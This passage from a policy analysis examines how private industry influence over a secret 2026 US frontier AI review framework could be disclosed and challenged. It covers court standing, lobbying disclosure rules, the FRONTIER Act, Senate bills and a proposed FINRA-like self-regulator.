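A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning a concrete injury that is present or imminent. On August 24, 2026, the Supreme Court applied this rule to a presidential order on elections. In March, Trump had told the Department of Homeland Security to compile lists of adult citizens in each state, the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting officials who give ballots to ineligible voters, and the Postal Service to propose a rule on ballot envelopes. A coalition of 23 states and the District of Columbia sued, and a judge in Massachusetts blocked the order for the midterm elections, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court lifts block on Trump mail voting executive order* (2026).

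In *Trump v. California* (2026), a majority of the US Supreme Court suspended that block while the government appealed. It reasoned that the order "neither requires nor forbids anything of anyone outside the Executive Branch", so any harm to the states depended on what agencies did next. When the states sued, nobody knew whether the Postal Service would propose a rule, how it would treat the comments or what the final version would require. The states could not create an injury by spending money to prepare, but they could challenge a final rule if it harmed them. The Court did not dismiss the lawsuit or decide whether the order was lawful. Three justices dissented.

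Trump also addressed the 2026 AI order's main instructions to agencies, so a lawsuit against the order itself would probably fail for the same reason. A developer could not rely on the cost of hiring staff to prepare for a review it might never undergo. But the comparison fails at the next stage, because a company harmed by the framework has no published text to challenge. The majority could point the states to a final rule because the Postal Service would have to publish one, and it had finalised that rule days before the decision. However, officials were already clearing trusted partners by late June, so some injuries from the review may be real rather than predicted.

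If officials held back a developer's model or rejected one of its customers, that developer would have the clearest injury. It would also have the most to lose by suing, because the same officials will review its next model. The government could argue that the developer had volunteered and so had harmed itself. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in the elections case would help the developer answer that argument. She cited a 1963 precedent that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution, but the majority did not think the states faced such a threat.

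A rejected customer has less to fear and could point to lost access. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, and losing such a right is about as concrete as this kind of injury gets. A company that only hoped to become a trusted partner would have to show that officials, not the developer, turned it down, which is difficult without the messages the government is withholding. A competitor might claim that it lost business because of a rival's early access, but it would need evidence of those losses.

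Campaign groups and researchers are in the weakest position to sue. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court held that losing a chance to comment is not enough unless the loss affects a concrete interest. A safety group that believes the 30-day window is too short could not sue on that ground alone. It can sue over records, because anyone whose FOIA request an agency refuses has standing. This is why the only known court case about the framework is over access to it.

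Even a plaintiff with standing may not get a ruling. Legion sued 11 days after the directive, and Commerce lifted the controls within a week. Officials who review models in weeks can usually settle or reverse a disputed decision before a judge rules on it. This helps the company concerned but sets no precedent for the next one.

### One telephone call, five recipients

Suppose a chief executive phones an official and asks to shorten a review window from 90 days to 30. She says that 90 days would let a Chinese competitor release first, and that her engineers can finish the relevant tests in three weeks. The official agrees and shortens the window. The table includes the FCC, which does not regulate AI models, because its disclosure rule is among the most detailed.

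| Who takes the call | What becomes public | When | Whose duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president, about a draft order | The signed order, with a 30-day window; nothing about the call | At least a day after signing | The White House must send the order for publication; nobody has to disclose the call |
| An agency head, before a proposal | A proposal with a 30-day window; nothing about the call, unless the agency relies on her data | When the agency publishes the proposal | The agency |
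| The same agency head, after proposing 90 days | The change to 30 days and the agency's reasons; a summary of the call only if the agency's own policy requires one | With the final rule; sooner for the summary, if there is one | The agency |
| OIRA's administrator, during review of the rule | The date, the participants and the subject | When OIRA posts the log entry | OIRA |
| An FCC commissioner, after a proposal | Who took part, and a summary of her arguments and data | Normally within two business days | The company |

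She would not appear in the lobbying register in any of these cases. A FOIA request could obtain an agency head's calendar or notes, if they exist and somebody knows to ask for them. Notes of the call to the president would stay closed to the public until at least January 2034.

A rival's ability to answer the claim that tests take three weeks would depend on whom the chief executive called and when. If she called the FCC, the rival could read the claim within days and file evidence that some tests take two months. If she called OIRA, the rival would know that she had called about the rule, but not what she had said. If she called the agency head after the proposal, the rival might first see the claim when the agency relied on it in the final rule. It could then ask a court to set the rule aside because the agency had not let anyone comment on important data. If she called the agency head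 before the proposal, the rival could comment on the 30-day window, but it would not know that officials had once preferred 90. If she called the president, the rival would have nothing to answer before the signing unless someone leaked the draft, as someone did in May.

An executive who wanted to keep her argument from competitors would therefore call the president or contact the agency early. Few companies can reach the president, so the difference in disclosure favours those that can. The 30-day window could still be right. The FCC might also adopt it, for the same reasons, after hearing from the rival.

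A call today about the existing framework would be harder to trace than most of these. Suppose she asks the national cyber director to finish reviews in 10 days instead of 30. The director could agree without publishing a proposal or a final rule. A FOIA request might eventually produce a note of the call, but an outsider would have little reason to file one, because the shorter reviews would change nothing the public can see.

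## What safeguards could be added, and what would they cost?

Five changes could make companies' private requests about AI requirements easier to see and answer. The executive branch could adopt three of them on its own, but Congress would have to act on the other two. A later president could undo the first three just as easily.

| Change | What the public would gain | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|
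| Publish the unclassified framework | The terms of the review, but not who shaped them | The president; a court could also order release in the FOIA case |
| Log outside contacts on AI orders | Who asked for what before the president signs | The president |
| "Permit but disclose" rule for the reviewing agencies | Companies' arguments about the framework | Each agency |
| Notice and comment, with a classified annex | A draft, and the agency's answers to its critics | Congress |
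| Wider lobbying disclosure | Executives' calls | Congress |

### Publishing the framework

On September 9, 2026, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the framework, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. They accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold parts of it, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also pointed out that Congress was writing its own AI legislation without having seen the framework.

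The signatories argued that secrecy hurts smaller and open-source developers. They wrote that a framework only the largest companies have read could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* explains that a developer that knows the terms of a review can prepare for them, while its competitors have to guess.

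The evidence for this harm is mixed. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its conversations, but Forlini's sources said that various smaller companies attended the August 4 briefing. According to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), many open-source developers may have no review to prepare for. They would still need the text to find out where the exemption ends. The letter gives no example of a developer that lost a customer or delayed a release because it could not read the framework.

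The administration has said little about why it wants secrecy. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in early August the administration would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. One official said only that the government does not have to broadcast everything unclassified, and the national cyber director's office later cited national security in refusing Protect Democracy's request. The Next Web had already made a more specific argument for secrecy, that publishing the framework would show adversaries what reviewers check and what they don't.

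That is a strong reason to hide the tests, but a much weaker one to hide who conducts the review, how long it takes or how officials choose trusted partners. The EU's code of practice names the four risks that every provider of the most capable models must assess, so at least one government has judged that much detail safe to publish. Secrecy also has drawbacks for security. An ally's testers would need to know whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed that as unanswered in October.

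To show how companies had changed the text, officials would have to release the earlier draft and the edits that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly submitted, as well as the final version.

### Logging contacts before an order is signed

The president could extend OIRA's meeting log to everyone in the White House who works on an AI order. To be useful, each entry would have to state what change the visitor asked for and appear before the signing. Even a two-day deadline would have been too slow for David Sacks's June 1 conversation with Trump, who signed the 2026 order the next day. The FCC deals with this problem by requiring same-day notices in the last week before a decision. A president could do the same and, except in an emergency, wait a few days after the last logged contact before signing.

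As co-chair of the president's science council, Sacks could count as an adviser whose conversations stay confidential. A log that covered anyone with a substantial financial stake in the order, whatever their title, would include him. It would also include some officials, so the White House would have to decide how large a stake someone must have before their discussions are made public.

Clinton used an executive order to create the duty to log OIRA meetings, and Trump could create this one the same way. Congress would find it harder. It already regulates how presidents keep their papers, but a law that made a president publish conversations before reaching a decision would probably face a constitutional challenge, and the Supreme Court's caution in the Cheney case suggests the president might win.

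The main objection to disclosure is that people would speak less frankly. Disclosure has not stopped people from seeking meetings at OIRA or the Surface Transportation Board, but there is no good direct evidence on how candid they are in those meetings.

Evasion may be the bigger problem. Executives who have the president's mobile number could call it, and the president would face no penalty for not logging the call. The log would work better for meetings with staff, because several people would know about them.

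### A disclosure rule for the reviewing agencies

After a president signs an order, much of the lobbying moves to the agencies that carry it out. Those agencies could adopt a version of the FCC's permit-but-disclose rule. A developer that asked the national cyber director to raise a threshold or shorten reviews would have two business days to file a public summary of its request and reasons. Agencies don't need a new statute to do this, because under *Vermont Yankee* they may add procedures of their own.

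Since the framework never had a published proposal, the disclosure duty would have to begin when the president orders agencies to start writing, which is earlier than the FCC's begins. If it had applied from June 2, 2026, the three companies would have had to disclose their joint edits while officials were still working on the draft. The rule would not cover the National Economic Council or other White House staff unless the president extended it to them.

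A company that needs an FCC licence has little choice but to obey the FCC's disclosure rule, whereas a developer in a voluntary programme could leave, or stay but stop volunteering information about dangerous flaws. A disclosure rule for such a programme should therefore cover attempts to change the general terms of the review and exempt vulnerability reports and the results of tests on particular models.

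Some conversations would concern both a single model and the general rules. Suppose a developer tells officials that the benchmark overstates its model's hacking ability and asks them to change the scoring method. The complaint is about one model, but a new method could move every developer's model closer to the threshold or further from it. The public summary could include the company's request and its reasons without revealing the test questions or the model's score. It is unknown whether developers would accept this. Their fear of export controls gives them a reason to stay in the programme, but not to share information freely.

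### Reporting executives' calls

Congress could close part of the lobbying register's largest gap by dropping the 20% test for senior executives of companies that already employ registered lobbyists. These companies would have to report any call in which an executive asked a covered official to change a specific requirement. The report would give the date, the office and the change requested, and would be due within days instead of after the end of the quarter. A small business owner who wrote twice to a senator would not have to register.

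The First Amendment protects lobbying as part of the right to petition the government. But the Supreme Court upheld an earlier disclosure law in *United States v. Harriss* (1954), after reading it narrowly to cover direct communication with members of Congress about legislation. That law required lobbyists to report which bills they were paid to support or oppose, which is more than the LDA now requires. A disclosure duty limited to direct requests about specific requirements would have a reasonable chance of surviving a constitutional challenge, although *Harriss* concerned Congress and not calls to a president.

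The change might not cover an investor who called on their own behalf, with no client and no registered company. Some people would also find ways around it, as some lobbyists apparently did when President Obama restricted the hiring of registered lobbyists. Congress could reduce both problems by also making officials publish the contacts, as the European Commission does.

### Notice and comment with a classified annex

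A statute could require an agency to put the general terms of frontier model review through notice and comment: which developers the review covers, how long it lasts, how officials choose trusted partners and how a company can contest a decision. The tests and their exact pass marks would go in a classified annex. Congress already attaches classified annexes to its intelligence authorisation bills. The statute would have to apply section 553 despite its exception for military functions, or the agency could use the exception to avoid publishing anything.

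A classified annex would bring back some of the unequal access the statute was meant to remove. Large developers employ people with security clearances, but most campaign groups and small companies don't. If officials consulted the developers about the annex, critics without clearances could not respond. Congress could require the agency to consult cleared experts with no stake in the industry and to log every contact about the annex, even if the log stayed classified and only congressional committees could read it.

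Delay is a serious objection to adding safeguards. Agencies wrote the framework in about 60 days, but the Commerce Department needed 11 months after Biden's order just to propose its reporting rule, and the EU code took about ten months from the close of the first consultation to the final text. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable "critical" incident. Since developers can release several models in three months, a rule that named particular tests could be obsolete before it took effect.

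An agency could take comments on the provisions that need not change with every model, such as the length of a review or the criteria for trusted partners, and update the annex without taking comments. It could also issue an interim rule at once and take comments while the rule was in force. GAO found that agencies often fail to follow up on interim rules, so Congress would do well to make this one expire after a year. The need for speed doesn't explain the present secrecy. If officials had published the framework on August 4 and allowed 30 days for comments, the period would have ended in early September, but at the end of October they were still refusing to release any of it.

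Companies also worry that a slow reviewer could hold up a release. A deadline could address this by letting a developer release its model even if the government has not finished testing. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such a review constrains developers only to the extent that the testing agency has enough staff to keep up. A deadline therefore protects companies from delay but exposes the public to the risk of models released before testing is complete.

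### The bills in Congress

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It supplies the legislative text for part of a broader draft the pair had already released, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. No vote on the bill has been reported.

Section 3 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every regulation made under the act to follow section 553. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would report to the department at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards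 were adequate. Private assessors would do most of this mandatory review.

The bill's redaction rules are a useful model. A developer could redact parts of its published reports to protect trade secrets, cyber security, public safety or national security, but it would have to describe the kind of information removed, justify the removal and send Commerce an unredacted copy. A similar duty on the agencies would have made it harder to withhold all seven pages of the framework.

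Section 3 does less about private influence. It doesn't require disclosure of contacts with officials, so companies could still do their most effective lobbying before Commerce published a proposal. It also lets Commerce raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This makes some sense, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed threshold would gradually cover weaker models. But it means that lobbying over the thresholds could only reduce the number of companies covered. The 180-day deadline for the main rules also leaves very little time to write a proposal, take comments and answer them.

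Senate bills are less developed on procedure. In 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up mandatory testing and would fine companies at least $1 million a day for not complying. That deadline would leave almost no time for public comment. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Mark Warner has introduced a bill for testing before deployment and voluntary reporting of safety incidents (IAPP, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*).

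Other senators have been privately negotiating a bipartisan bill. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported on September 14 that the bill might require companies to show that they are taking reasonable precautions against harm. Semafor found that AI companies and advocacy groups were already giving Senate staff feedback on a draft that the public had not seen. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Private feedback on an unpublished bill is also undisclosed influence, but a bill at least becomes public before Congress votes on it. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

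### An industry self-regulator

The administration has also considered giving the industry a formal part in writing the rules. In July, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The plan would have given technology companies and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting safety standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan that week, and the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised it.

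A draft executive order to create a self-regulatory body circulated inside the administration and then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, which relied on two people who had seen the draft. The administration has not published the draft, so outsiders can't tell how the body would have made its rules, which is the most important detail for judging whether it would reduce undisclosed influence.

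Both plans were modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, FINRA must file proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and generally decides whether to approve them. Some routine changes take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them.

| | Ordinary agency rule | FINRA rule | Frontier model framework |
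|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the draft | The agency | FINRA | Agencies, "with AI developers" |
| Does the public see it? | Yes, in the normal case | Yes, once FINRA files it | No |
| Time limit | Usually none | Normally 45 days for the SEC to act after publication, and up to 240 in a disputed case | 60 days to write it |
| Private contacts during drafting | No general duty to disclose | No general duty to disclose | No general duty to disclose |

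An AI body that followed the same procedure would have to make its proposals public, and the deadlines would limit delay. But companies would do much of their bargaining inside the body before it filed anything. Because FINRA is not a federal agency, FOIA doesn't cover its internal papers, only what it gives the SEC. The public would know that the industry had helped write a rule, but perhaps not which company had wanted which clause.

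The make-up of the board could partly compensate. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes a majority of independent members and would have developers elect the industry's representatives jointly, so that no company owned a seat. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that even a public majority can drift towards the industry as its members' interests change. It compares industry funding to bond issuers' payments to the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. It adds that a body with early access to every company's models would be a prime target for spies, a danger FINRA has never faced on this scale.

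Thomas concludes that only legislation could make membership in the body compulsory and its rules binding. Courts don't let a private body's rules take effect without government approval, and some have suggested that the supervising agency must be able to edit them. An executive order could set up a voluntary version, but the body would have to file proposals for public comment only if the president wrote that duty into the order.

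Thomas also argues that an ordinary agency could not move as fast in practice, because Congress does not exempt particular agencies from the APA. But it exempted export controls from most of the APA in 2018. Congress could give an AI agency a much narrower exemption, with short comment periods and firm deadlines, without having the industry write the first draft. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, likewise sees only a narrow role for self-regulators, alongside public oversight.

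### Would formal procedures favour wealthy companies?

More procedure means more work for lawyers, and the largest companies can afford the most lawyers. Businesses already file far more comments than public interest groups do, and a small AI developer might not have anyone to read a long proposal, let alone answer it within 30 days.

It is fairer to compare a comment period with having no formal procedure. In the EPA dockets that Wagner and colleagues studied, industry outnumbered public interest groups by about 120 to 1 in informal contacts before a proposal, but by only about 15 to 1 in comments afterwards. A comment period doesn't replace the private contacts, but it lets a small developer that knows nobody in Washington comment on a framework it might otherwise never see.

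Funding could narrow the remaining gap. In the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission covered some groups' costs of taking part in its rulemakings, but Congress later ended the programme. A cheaper step would be for agencies to call the small developers and independent researchers who are likely to disagree with the large companies. They could do this before finishing the draft, and publish what each side told them.
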